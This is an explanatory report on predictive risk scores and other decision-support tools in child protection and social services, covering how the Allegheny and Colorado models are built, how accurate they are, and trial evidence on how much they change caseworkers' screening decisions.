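# AI decision support for social caseworkers and how much it changes their decisions

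## What do caseworkers decide, and how can we tell whether a tool changes it?

Caseworkers are employees of social services agencies who assess clients and decide, alone or in a team, what the agency does. They work in child protection, employment services, housing and benefits offices. Many now have software that analyses client records and produces a score, a category, a draft or a suggested answer for them to review. Agencies usually present this software as support for a human decision. How much it changes decisions is hard to measure, because a caseworker who agrees with the software might have reached the same conclusion alone. The strongest evidence comes from child protection in the United States, where researchers have run randomised trials and studied technical accidents that showed a score to some workers but not others.

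### From the hotline call to the courtroom

Child protection agencies investigate reports of abuse and neglect, provide services to families, place children with relatives or foster families when home is unsafe, and later arrange their return or adoption (Child Welfare Information Gateway, *How the Child Welfare System Works*, a federal factsheet, 2025). A case starts with a referral, a report to the agency that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how one large county in the western United States handles referrals. A hotline worker takes the call, questions the person reporting and enters the referral in the case management system. A hotline supervisor then sends emergencies, such as an infant locked in a car, straight to the caseworker on duty or the police, and dismisses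 or redirects calls that contain no allegation of abuse or neglect. The remaining referrals need a screening decision.

Screening in a referral means sending it for investigation, and screening it out means closing it without one. According to Child Welfare Information Gateway, the usual test is whether there is enough information to justify an investigation and whether the situation would meet the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. Who applies the test varies. In the western county, a supervisor or administrator leads a team with up to three caseworkers, and the teams meet for an hour in the morning or the afternoon. About a quarter of hotline calls never reach a team because they meet none of the state law's conditions for team review, such as a child under six in the home or two earlier screen-outs within a year. The hotline supervisor decides those with a colleague. In Allegheny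 County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners and their supervisors make more than 80 screening decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

After a report is screened in, a caseworker investigates the allegation. Some jurisdictions send lower-risk families down a less intrusive track, called alternative or differential response. The agency then decides whether the evidence substantiates the allegation and whether to open a case, which can bring supervision, counselling or other services. The agency can ask for a child's removal, but a court rules on it. If the agency concludes that it needs a court's authority to keep the child safe, it starts a case in juvenile court, where, as Child Welfare Information Gateway explains, a judge can order temporary shelter care, services or a ban on contact. At a later hearing, the judge decides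 whether maltreatment occurred and whether the child stays under the court's jurisdiction.

A hotline tool reaches only the first of these people. Allegheny County, which has used a predictive model for screening since 2016, shows the score to call screeners and their supervisors but never to investigators or later caseworkers. *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) reports that lawyers and judges had not yet used such a model in a child protection case.

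At each step, only some cases go forward. Agencies received 4.365 million referrals in federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog's digest of the federal statistics. CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) gives a lower total for that year, 4,087,496, which would put the share nearer half. It also counts 532,228 children whom agencies found to be victims. The Heritage Foundation (2026) reproduces figures from Idaho's child welfare agency that extend to placement. The agency assessed 15,800 of 24,400 referrals and judged 14,100 of those safe and 1,700 unsafe. Of the unsafe cases, 1,400 led to a placement, which is fewer than six for every hundred referrals.

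If a screening tool shifted the screening rate by one percentage point nationwide, it would change the decision on more than 40,000 referrals a year. Very few of those families would otherwise have lost a child to foster care. For most of them, the stake is the investigation itself, which Haim and Vaithianathan call burdensome and often stigmatising. Closing the referral of a child in real danger is a much rarer mistake than investigating a family unnecessarily, but it can be fatal.

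### Job counsellors, housing assessors and benefits workers

Caseworkers in the other services make similar decisions. A job counsellor decides how much help a jobseeker gets and which training or programme to offer. In many countries, the counsellor also decides whether to report a missed appointment, which may cost the client part of a benefit. A housing assessor decides whether a household counts as homeless under the local rules, how urgent its need is, and what kind of housing or support to propose. A benefits worker decides whether an applicant qualifies and for how much, and whether to check a payment that looks wrong.

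What counts as an error depends on the type of decision. A benefits question often has a right answer in the regulations, which a second official can quickly check. Job counsellors and child protection workers have to judge what will happen months later, and they never learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. In housing, when there are fewer flats than applicants, a tool that moves one household up the list moves another down, even if it assesses both correctly.

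### The tools

The most common aid in American child protection is Structured Decision Making, a points-based checklist from the Wisconsin organisation Evident Change. The worker answers a fixed set of questions about the family, the form adds and deducts points for the answers, and the total gives a level of risk. Separate forms cover starting an investigation, deciding its outcome, planning the case, returning a child and closing the case. About two thirds of states have some version of it, according to Allegheny County. One weakness is that the answers include the worker's own judgement. Another, which Haim and Vaithianathan note, is that many states and counties use the same weights without checking them against local cases.

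A predictive risk model needs fewer answers from the worker. It is a statistical model, fitted to past case records, that estimates the probability of a later event such as removal from home. Most of these tools show the worker the estimate as a risk score from 1 to 20. The model used in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied doesn't take into account what the caller has just alleged, although the legal test for screening depends on it. A third kind of tool sorts clients into categories. Employment services use these tools to group jobseekers by their prospects of finding work, and often offer each group a different package of support. Language models are the newest kind. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2026) lists several uses for them in child welfare, including answering policy questions, summarizing long case histories and helping with documentation.

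Predictive models have been more accurate than checklists where researchers have compared the two. In a California comparison cited by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 74.9 percent of the children whom the model placed in its top 7 percent for risk later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group at the top of the Structured Decision Making scale. The county has an interest in this result because it owns the best-known model. Even if the result is right, it measures only the tool's accuracy. An accurate score may not change a decision, because the worker may ignore it or already know what it shows.

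### How widely agencies use them

Most American child welfare agencies still assess risk with manual tools, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that funds much of this work. Counts of predictive models vary with what they include. Trail reports that a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, which covered models of neighbourhoods as well as of individual children, found that as many as 26 states had experimented with predictive models and at least 11 were using them. In December 2025, the federal agency held a roundtable on the subject with representatives of 21 state and local child welfare agencies. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that only four of the states represented (California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania)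 had counties that used such models.

Use has grown since then. According to FREOPP, a think tank that favours the technology, by mid-2026 Idaho had deployed a model statewide for intake and for the supervision of investigations, and Los Angeles County had extended its pilot to the whole county. But a state can give up its checklist without turning to prediction. West Virginia is replacing Structured Decision Making with S.A.F.E., a practice model that follows a family from the first assessment until the child has a permanent home (*Lawmakers briefed on new safe child welfare case system*, The Inter-Mountain, 2026).

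In May 2026 the federal Administration for Children and Families announced a $6 million programme to pay for more trials of the technology. Its Children's Bureau set out the terms in *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), notice HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037. The notice provides for ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 over three years. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, although counties had done most of the work with such models until then. Recipients may use the money for hotline screening, flagging high-risk cases during an investigation, balancing caseloads or matching children with foster families, among other things. They must monitor and recalibrate the model, set its risk thresholds, let staff override it, and evaluate the project.

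The agency received 21 applications and awarded roughly $600,000 each to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Alex Adams, who heads the agency, told the outlet that all ten projects concern "decision support, not decision making", but they otherwise differ a good deal. Nebraska will build its own statewide platform without an outside vendor, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). Indiana's pilot, under way by the start of December 2026, is meant to match foster children with families and does not involve the hotline, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using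 Algorithm* (2026).

### Agreement, overrides and the effect of access

Agencies might use three figures to try to find out whether any of these projects changes decisions. The agreement rate is the share of decisions that match the tool's output, whether or not the tool caused them. The override rate is the share of the tool's recommendations that workers don't follow. If the tool makes a recommendation in every case, these two rates add up to 100 percent and give the same information. The effect of access is the difference in decisions, or in later outcomes for clients, between cases where workers could consult the tool and comparable cases where they could not.

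Workers can agree with a tool most of the time even if seeing its recommendations barely changes how often they agree. Suppose that a tool recommends screening in or screening out each of 100 referrals. With the recommendations hidden, workers would make the matching decision in 80 of them, because workers and tool respond to many of the same facts. With the recommendations shown, they match in 82. The net effect of access on agreement is 2 percentage points, although the 82 percent agreement rate and 18 percent override rate might lead a reader to conclude that the tool determines most decisions.

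Even those 2 points are a balance of movements in both directions. The 100 referrals might break down like this:

| | Match with tool shown | Depart with tool shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with tool hidden | 77 | 3 | 80 |
| Depart with tool hidden | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Here the tool changed eight decisions. Five moved towards its recommendation and three moved away, perhaps because an implausible score made a worker look harder at the file. Nobody can observe the four inner cells, because each referral gets only one decision, with the tool or without it. A study can recover only the totals of 80 and 82, which are consistent with anywhere from 2 to 38 changed decisions. A small effect of access therefore rules out a large net shift, but many decisions could still have changed in opposite directions.

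The overall screen-in rate can also stay the same while individual decisions change. If a tool leads workers to screen in five more high-risk referrals and five fewer low-risk ones, the total doesn't change, but ten families get a different decision. Researchers can detect this by comparing decisions at each level of risk. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, screen-in rates fell for the lowest-scoring referrals and rose for the highest-scoring ones, according to the county's review.

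Allegheny County also has an override rate that is hard to interpret. In the tool's early period, a score of 18 or more triggered a mandatory screen-in unless a supervisor overrode it, and supervisors overrode about a quarter of these. That could mean that supervisors were exercising independent judgment, or that the tool decided the other three quarters. Before the county had any tool, however, its screeners screened out about one in four of the highest-risk referrals, so an override rate of a quarter could arise even if the tool had no influence. This does not show that the tool had no influence, and the two figures may not cover identical groups of cases.

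### Comparing like with like

Measuring the effect of access to a tool requires comparing cases handled with it to similar cases handled without it. The simplest comparison is with cases from before the agency introduced the tool, but other things change over time too. One evaluation in Allegheny County found that the rate at which the agency opened cases fell by 20 percent among the referrals that the tool covers. The rate fell by a similar proportion among a separate class of referrals, those that go to child protective services proper, so the evaluators could not attribute the drop to the tool.

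Random assignment deals with this directly. A computer picks about half the referrals at random and shows the score only for those. Severity, season and the temperament of the worker on duty then differ between the groups only by chance, and these differences shrink slowly as the number of referrals grows. To reliably detect a rise from 80 to 82 percent by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 6,000 referrals in each group, and more if the same few workers decide many of them. A trial with a few hundred cases could miss such an effect.

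Sometimes an accident serves nearly the same purpose. In Haim and Vaithianathan's county, because of a limitation in the case management system, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The researchers used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each pairing one client with one referral, and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how decisions changed in the two sessions once the tool was available. They found modest changes, mostly among low-risk referrals. Vaithianathan helped create the Allegheny tool, so a finding of small effects does not favor her own line of work.

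Both designs usually count every case in which workers could have looked at the tool, including those in which they did not. Statisticians call the result an intention-to-treat effect. It estimates the effect of installing the tool, which is what an agency director would want to know, but it understates the effect of reading the score. If workers opened the score in half of the referrals, an overall effect of 2 points would correspond to 4 points in the cases where they looked, provided that an unopened score changes nothing. What workers learn from the tool can also influence their decisions in the comparison cases, which makes the measured difference too small. For example, a supervisor who learns from the morning's scores which family histories to worry about may apply that lesson in the afternoon.

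A tool can change a caseworker's decision without improving the client's life. Trail gave about 250 lawyers, judges and law students two written cases, asked whether they would remove the child, then showed each of them a high, medium or low risk score at random and asked again. High scores shifted the answers on removal and placement in both cases, while medium and low scores did so less consistently. This is good evidence that a score can influence professionals, at least in written cases and when the researcher has told them that the algorithm is 90 percent accurate. The study can't show whether the new answers were better, because there was no real child whose later history could be checked.

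Field studies can follow real children, but researchers have to choose which outcomes to count. Removals may fall because homes became safer or because the agency overlooked danger. Repeat referrals may fall because there is less abuse, or because fewer teachers and doctors are in a position to notice it. Injuries treated in hospitals are a better measure because they are recorded without any decision by the child protection agency, but they are rare and don't capture most neglect.

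## How does a tool turn case records into a risk score?

The predictive risk models in Colorado and Allegheny County have nearly the same design because the researcher Rhema Vaithianathan led the teams that built both. The developers took referrals from years ago and reconstructed what government files contained on the day of each call. They checked which of the children had entered foster care within two years, then fitted a formula that separates those children from the others as well as possible. Software applies the formula to each new referral. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the Colorado model with 4,681 children in a large county. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) describes that county's first version, used from August 2016 to November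 2018, and its replacement.

### The records

The historical data form a table with one row for each child on each referral. For example, a call on 1 July 2013 about two siblings gives two rows. Each row holds the family's history only up to the day of the call, and a final column shows whether the child entered foster care in the following two years.

The other columns, which statisticians call features, come from linked databases. Allegheny County draws on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and mental health records, and added birth records for the second version. Software counts past events for everyone on the referral, including siblings, parents and the alleged perpetrator. The second version started with 451 candidate features, including the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 days, the share of the past year that a parent spent in the county jail, whether Medicaid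 (public health insurance for people on low incomes) paid for the child's birth, and whether the call came in the morning.

Colorado's model uses fewer kinds of data than Allegheny's but many more records, with about 500,000 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014 compared with 82,211 in Allegheny's second version. It uses several hundred features, none of them race, ethnicity or disability. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection, so it had much less information to use for the 29 percent of children in the trial whose families had no such history. Workers could already look up almost all of the information in the model.

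Linking records introduces mistakes. Allegheny's software matches people across databases by probability, so a parent who appears under two identification numbers may be linked to only part of their history. In April 2017, about one in ten referrals there got no score because the files held only basic demographic facts about the people involved. Live data can also differ from the historical data used to build the formula. Some features in the first version relied on tables that staff fill in only after screening. When the classification of mental health diagnoses changed, the weights fitted to the old categories no longer suited the incoming data, and analysts had to find the problem manually.

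### The predicted event

Ideally, developers would predict the harm that a child would suffer if the agency did nothing. No agency has data on that, because agencies don't leave a large group of referred children without intervention for two years. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are objective outcomes, but in almost five years only 21 children in Allegheny County died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral, far too few to fit a model with a hundred weights. The county also considered predicting confirmed maltreatment, but most of its referrals fall into a legal category in which confirmation is not defined in a very meaningful way.

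The first version of the Allegheny model predicted a new referral if screeners closed the case and removal from home if they sent it for investigation. Screeners saw whichever score was higher. The county later stopped predicting new referrals, partly because repeated calls can come from a custody dispute, and partly because those scores added nothing to the removal scores when the developers compared both with hospital injuries. Since December 2018, the model has predicted only removal within two years. Colorado's developers chose the same event. Grimon and Mills call removal one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records, although it involves some discretion.

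### The formula

Both current designs use logistic regression with a lasso penalty. For each child, the model multiplies every feature x by a weight b, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If a child's features add up to −3, the predicted probability of removal is 4.7 percent. Another feature that adds 0.7 to the sum doubles the odds and raises the probability to 9.1 percent. The same feature would add far more percentage points for a child whose probability was already 30 percent.

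To find the weights, a computer searches for the values that make this quantity as small as possible, where y is 1 for a child who entered foster care and 0 for a child who did not, and n is the number of rows:

−(1/n) Σᵢ ( yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ) + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The part before λ measures how badly the predictions fit past outcomes. It grows quickly when the model gives a low probability of removal to a child who was removed, or a high one to a child who stayed at home. Minimising this part alone would fit the weights to coincidences in the historical data, and with hundreds of overlapping features there are many. The second part, the lasso penalty, grows in proportion to the size of each weight, positive or negative, and so pulls all the weights towards zero. A feature's weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it slightly away from zero would improve the fit by more than it increases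 the penalty.

The number λ sets the size of the lasso's penalty on the weights. Allegheny's developers chose it by dividing their training data into ten parts, fitting the model on nine and testing it on the tenth, and repeating this for each part. Of the 451 features, 126 kept a nonzero weight. These weights do not identify causes of abuse. They do not identify the strongest individual predictors either, because when two features carry almost the same information, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other.

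*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) compared the lasso with two more elaborate methods, random forests and boosted trees, which combine hundreds of small decision trees. All three were almost equally accurate, but the tree methods would have been harder to debug. Colorado's developers considered the same alternatives and chose the lasso because it runs faster.

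### Twenty bands

Workers mostly discuss a score from 1 to 20 rather than a probability. To set the scores, the developers rank historical child-referrals by predicted probability and divide the list into 20 equal bands. A score of 20 means that the child's predicted risk would fall in the highest 5 percent of that list, and a score of 1 means the lowest 5 percent. Because the score is a rank, the same increase in score can reflect very different increases in predicted risk. In Colorado, the predicted chance of removal rises by about 14 percentage points between scores 1 and 15, and by another 34 between 15 and 20.

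When a referral names several children, Allegheny's tool uses the highest score among them, and Colorado's shows that score most prominently. High scores are therefore more common among referrals than among children. The score bands are defined so that the top three contain 15 percent of child-referrals, yet 24 percent of Allegheny's referrals had a top score of 18 or more and involved a child of 16 or younger. The second version of Allegheny's tool marks these referrals for investigation by default.

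### How accurate are the predictions?

Developers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen child who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Colorado model and Allegheny's second version both reached 0.76, and Haim and Vaithianathan report 0.762 for the similar model in their western county. In roughly one in four such pairs, each model gives the higher risk to the child who did not enter foster care.

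An AUC is reliable only if the data used to test a model are independent of the data used to fit it, and in Allegheny's first test they were not. The developers had put each child in only one of the two datasets, but they had not kept siblings together. Siblings share parents, a family history and often an outcome, so the data used to fit the model partly revealed the outcomes of many children in the test. The county first reported an AUC of about 0.77 for predicting removal and later corrected it to 0.70. For the second version, the developers kept all the children on a referral in the same dataset.

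A model is calibrated if, among the children it gives a 14 percent chance of removal, about 14 percent are removed. A model can rank children well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a calibrated model would make them all too low but leave the AUC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same. A model that gives every child the average rate is calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish between children.

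The Colorado display showed workers the predicted probability for each score in a corner of the screen. If those figures are right, 10,000 children spread evenly over the 20 bands would fare as follows:

| Score | Predicted chance of removal within two years | Removed, out of 500 | Not removed, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.5% | fewer than 3 | more than 497 |
| 15 | 14% | 70 | 430 |
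| 20 | 48% | 240 | 260 |

About half of the children with the highest possible score are not removed from their homes. The ranking can still be good, because removal is uncommon. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 children are eventually removed, close to the 9 percent in Allegheny's historical records. The highest score then goes to 24 percent of the children who are removed (about 240) and only 3 percent of those who are not (about 270). The second group is slightly larger because nine times as many children stay at home.

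The model also misses many removals. When Allegheny's developers tested the second version on held-out referrals, the rule for marking cases as high-risk flagged about a quarter of them. Fewer than half of the flagged referrals ended in a child's removal, and the rule caught only 54 percent of all the referrals that did.

Even the 48 percent may be too high for present-day Colorado. The model's probabilities are based on removal rates from 2010 to 2014. If an agency now removes fewer children, every displayed probability overstates the risk, even though the ranking may still hold. If the top band had held 5 percent of the children in the trial and 48 percent of that band had been removed, those removals alone would have amounted to 2.4 percent of all the children, but only 2 percent were removed in total. Many of the children were followed for much less than two years, which explains part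 of the gap. But Haim and Vaithianathan's figures also suggest that the probabilities are too high. Around 2 percent of the children whom screening teams discussed were removed within 720 days, although the average score was 11, near the middle of the scale. Some of those children also had a shortened follow-up, and the most urgent cases never reached the teams. An agency that shows workers percentages should check them against recent outcomes, because the AUC doesn't measure whether the percentages are accurate.

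### What the score leaves out

The largest gap in the Colorado model, as in the western county's, is that it does not use the current allegation. It runs on state servers that do not receive the text of new referrals. Grimon and Mills describe how the trial county trained its workers to handle this. State law requires an investigation if the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. If the new report does not amount to abuse or neglect in law, the team should not send an investigator, even if the child has a long history and a high score.

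The first version of Allegheny's tool deliberately left out the allegation. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) explains that it considered the model best at assessing long-term risk and thought screeners could weigh the current allegation themselves. Screeners disagreed and asked the county to include it, which the county did because this increased their confidence in the score. The second version therefore includes the category of the allegation, such as neglect, truancy or a caregiver's substance abuse, but nothing else from the caller's account. One drawback is that a screener who is alarmed by an allegation and then sees a high score may take the score as independent confirmation, even though the allegation helped produce it.

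A score is also slow to reflect change. When a father stops drinking, his record of past referrals stays the same. A family that has just moved from another state may have almost no record, whatever happened there.

### Does removal measure danger?

Critics' main objection to these models is that removal results from a series of decisions by the authorities, from the hotline to the court. Two children in equal danger can have different outcomes because a school or a clinic watches one family more closely. A formula fitted to such outcomes will give high scores to the kinds of families that agencies took children from in the past, whether or not those children were in the most danger. Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that this concern is valid and write that their models may be predicting "institutionalized or system response" instead of the underlying risk.

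A second difficulty is that the records show what happened to each child only under the action the agency took. Among children referred in Allegheny County between March 2010 and April 2014, 13 percent of those screened in were placed in foster care within two years, compared with 5 percent of those screened out. Screeners probably picked out the more dangerous homes, and investigations themselves probably led to some removals, but the records don't show how much each contributed. If services made a dangerous home safe, the child counts as a case without removal, which lowers the predicted risk for similar families. The developers fitted the second version of the tool only to referrals that screeners had sent for investigation, but the county also applies it to the rest, including kinds of referral that screeners almost always closed.

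Past decisions also enter the model through its input variables, so choosing a different target would not remove the problem. New York City's child protection agency built its model on cases from 2013 and 2014 in which a child suffered severe harm. According to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*, an article strongly critical of the agency, the model's 279 variables include earlier investigations that ended without a finding of abuse or neglect. One unfounded investigation can therefore make the next one more likely. But earlier reports help predict later events, so a model without them would be less accurate.

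Allegheny County replies that judges decide on placements, and that parents, children and the county all have lawyers, which makes the outcome reasonably independent of the agency. This is only partly convincing, because a judge can reject a removal that the agency requests but does not look for endangered children whom the agency has overlooked. The county also blurs the distinction between harm and removal in its public description of the model. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says that the score estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years, whereas the methodology published in 2019 predicts removal.

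### Scores and hospital injuries

Hospital records provide a better defence of the score because they do not depend on a caseworker's judgement. For the first version of the tool, the developers and two physicians at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh linked referrals to the hospital's files. Among children with a score of 20, 3.14 percent had been to the hospital because of a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those with a score of 1. The difference was much smaller for accidental falls, which have less to do with maltreatment (5.25 against 3.79 percent). These figures use each child's highest score and include injuries from before the referral, so they show an association between scores and injuries, not that the score predicts later injuries.

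The developers also tested the second version against injuries after the referral, and the results were weaker. The odds of a later hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high for children on high-risk referrals as for the rest. As a check, the developers looked at cancer, which a model of maltreatment should not predict. The odds ratio for cancer was 1.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.61. Vaithianathan and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the score identifies abuse-related injuries specifically. But the interval for cancer includes 1.46, so the test can't show that the score is more closely related to abuse than to cancer. Among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 and statistically significant.

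The Colorado evidence is stronger. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records that the model's developers never had, and looked at children in the trial's control group, whose scores the screening teams could not see. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, urgent admissions and visits related to substance abuse, into one index of harm. The index rose with the risk score. It was also 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for the other children, which supports using removal as the outcome to predict. Poverty could account for some of this, since it can lead to both more emergency visits and more contact with the agency. The score does contain information about danger to children, but nobody has established how much it reflects that danger and how much it reflects the agency's habits.

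Even a child with a high predicted chance of removal is unlikely to die from maltreatment. In data from the first version of Allegheny's tool, maltreatment had killed or nearly killed about one in 1,000 referred children. Under the developers' fitted equation, the figure rises to about six in 1,000 for a child with a 50 percent predicted chance of removal.

### Poor predictions in Illinois and Japan

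Illinois used a tool that tried to directly predict the rarest outcomes, death and severe maltreatment. Rapid Safety Feedback, from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner Mindshare Technology, compared each child in a new case with past victims and gave the child a score from 1 to 100. In December 2017 the state's child welfare agency ended the $366,000 programme. The agency's director, Beverly Walker, said the tool "wasn't predicting any of the bad cases", according to an Associated Press (2017) report on a Chicago Tribune investigation. Children whom the tool had not flagged as high-risk had died. The Tribune found data-entry errors in two of those cases, and many children's files had no link to investigations of their siblings or of other adults in the home.

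The tool also flagged many children as high risk. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reports that the tool gave 4,100 children a 90 percent or greater probability of death or injury. If those probabilities were right, about 3,700 of them would have died or been injured. Eckerd Connects replied that the scores only measured how closely a child matched past cases, and that the wording on the state's portal, since corrected, had been confusing. It also blamed errors in the data Illinois had supplied, and said the 4,100 were less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. That is a reasonable response to the complaint that the tool flagged too many children. But workers had been reading a measure of similarity as a probability, and the two differ enormously for an event this rare.

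Japan's Children and Families Agency spent 1 billion yen (about $6.7 million) on a tool to help staff judge whether children in temporary custody could safely return to their parents, but stopped before deploying it. In tests the tool was wrong 62 percent of the time, according to Unseen Japan, citing the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* (Sakamaki, 2025) gives a figure of about 60 percent and describes the decision as a postponement. Random guessing between safe and unsafe would be wrong about half the time, so the testers were probably judging graded scores, and the percentage is not comparable with an AUC.

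The training data are one possible explanation. The agency used 5,000 cases, about a hundredth of the number used for the Colorado model, and all of them were confirmed abuse. Such data may help to distinguish severe abuse from milder abuse, but they include no children who were safe at home. The agency has since turned to AI to reduce paperwork, and in January 2026 the Children and Families Agency's *Notice of Procurement* (2026) invited bids for a uniform set of AI tools for child consultation centres across the country.

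## What does the caseworker see, and what may she do with it?

Professionals make the decisions in Allegheny County, the two Colorado counties that ran trials, and New York City, but the models' output affects their work in different ways. Allegheny and the Colorado counties use models of very similar design. In Allegheny, a high score sets the decision to "investigate" unless a supervisor changes it. In Colorado, a screening team can consider the score alongside other information or ignore it. In New York City, caseworkers never see a score, but a ranking by predicted risk determines which investigations get a second look.

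### Allegheny County's two protocols

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse as the state defines it. The county may close other referrals, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These made up about 82 percent of referrals after the county introduced the tool, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). The tool scores every referral for which it has enough data, but the score affects screening only for referrals the county may close.

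A call screener first reviews the allegations and looks up the family's history in the county's databases. She runs the tool only after that, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan explain in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026). She must run it before anyone can finalise the decision, and a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). She then makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides.

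What appears on her screen depends on the score and the children's ages:

| | High-risk protocol | Low-risk protocol | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in 2019 | Score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | Score of 10 or less, and all children 12 or older | All other referrals |
| Rule in April 2024 | Unchanged | Score of 12 or less, and all children 7 or older | All other referrals |
| Share of referrals under the 2019 rule | 24% | 4% | 72% |
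| On the screen | A high-risk label, no number | A low-risk label, no number | The score, on a bar from green (1) to red (20) |
| Default | Investigate | Close | None |

The shares come from Vaithianathan and colleagues, and the newer rules from a 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. County documents are inconsistent about whether the high-risk protocol also covers referrals whose youngest child is exactly 16. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the third version of the model, in use since July 2019, as the most recent.

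The low-risk protocol has expanded considerably. Consider a referral about two children aged 8 and 10 with a score of 12. Under the 2019 rule, the caseworker would have seen the score and the decision would have been left open. Under the 2024 rule, the default is to close the referral. Yet a child with that score would rank above 55 percent of the historical cases, if the third version's scale works like the second's.

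Hiding the number also has a drawback. A supervisor considering an override knows that the score is at least 18, but not whether it is 18 or 20. In the similar Colorado model, predicted risk climbs most steeply at the top of the scale, so the label hides the score in the range where each point adds the most predicted risk.

### Do the defaults change decisions?

A default makes disagreeing with it more work than agreeing. A supervisor who agrees that a high-risk referral needs investigation can let the default stand, while one who disagrees has to override it and justify the decision in writing. Overriding the low-risk default seems to take less work. The county's 2019 document says staff must override it to investigate, but Rittenhouse and colleagues report that staff don't need a supervisor's approval to do so.

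In 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and it was considering a stronger approach. From December 2016 to November 2018, when the county still called the high-risk default a "mandatory screen-in", staff sent 61 percent of the referrals it covered for investigation and closed the other 39 percent. Researchers had found an override rate of only about a quarter for the tool's early period. The county's explanation was that many of the children were older and had long histories with the agency, but the new allegation did not seem to the screeners like abuse or neglect.

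Staff investigated 47 percent of referrals in the next lower risk category, which had no default. The 14-percentage-point difference does not measure the effect of the default, because the referrals also differed in risk.

Later studies don't isolate the default's effect either. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, found that its effects on racial gaps were concentrated among high-risk referrals, where the default usually applies. We would expect this pattern if the default works, but a high-risk warning alone might also have produced it. The county's second impact evaluation measured the combined effect of the tool and the accompanying policy changes.

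The age rule allows a better test. A referral with a score of 18 falls under the protocol if the youngest child is 15, but not if the youngest is 17. Comparing how often supervisors investigate referrals on either side of the age limit would come close to measuring the effect of the default, though not exactly, because the screener sees the score only when the protocol doesn't apply.

### Seeing the score after forming a view

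Allegheny's screeners see the score late in their review, and teams in Douglas County, Colorado, seem to have done the same. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 team meetings there, covering 207 referrals. The county had randomly chosen which teams had access to the score. The paper describes workers justifying differences between their decisions and the score, which suggests that they had usually formed a view before they considered it.

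Showing a score late is meant to protect independent judgement. A worker who has already weighed the allegation can treat the score as a second opinion. If she saw a score of 19 first, she might interpret everything she read afterwards as confirming it.

There is little direct evidence that the order matters. The Colorado trials varied whether teams could see the score, not when. Eiermann and colleagues found only two instances of workers changing their decisions in response to high scores. Late display may have protected independent judgement, or the scores may have added little to what the teams already knew. A score shown late can still influence people. In Trail's experiment, high scores shifted the answers of lawyers and judges who had already committed to an answer before seeing the score.

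Showing the score late can also leave dangerous cases waiting. In late 2017, Allegheny's call-screening office was short-staffed and had more calls than usual. Screeners began sorting referrals into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the tool. Some referrals they had judged probably not serious got high-risk scores when they ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. No frontline manager reported the problem, and the county admits it was lucky to notice. It has since monitored how long referrals wait for a score and a decision.

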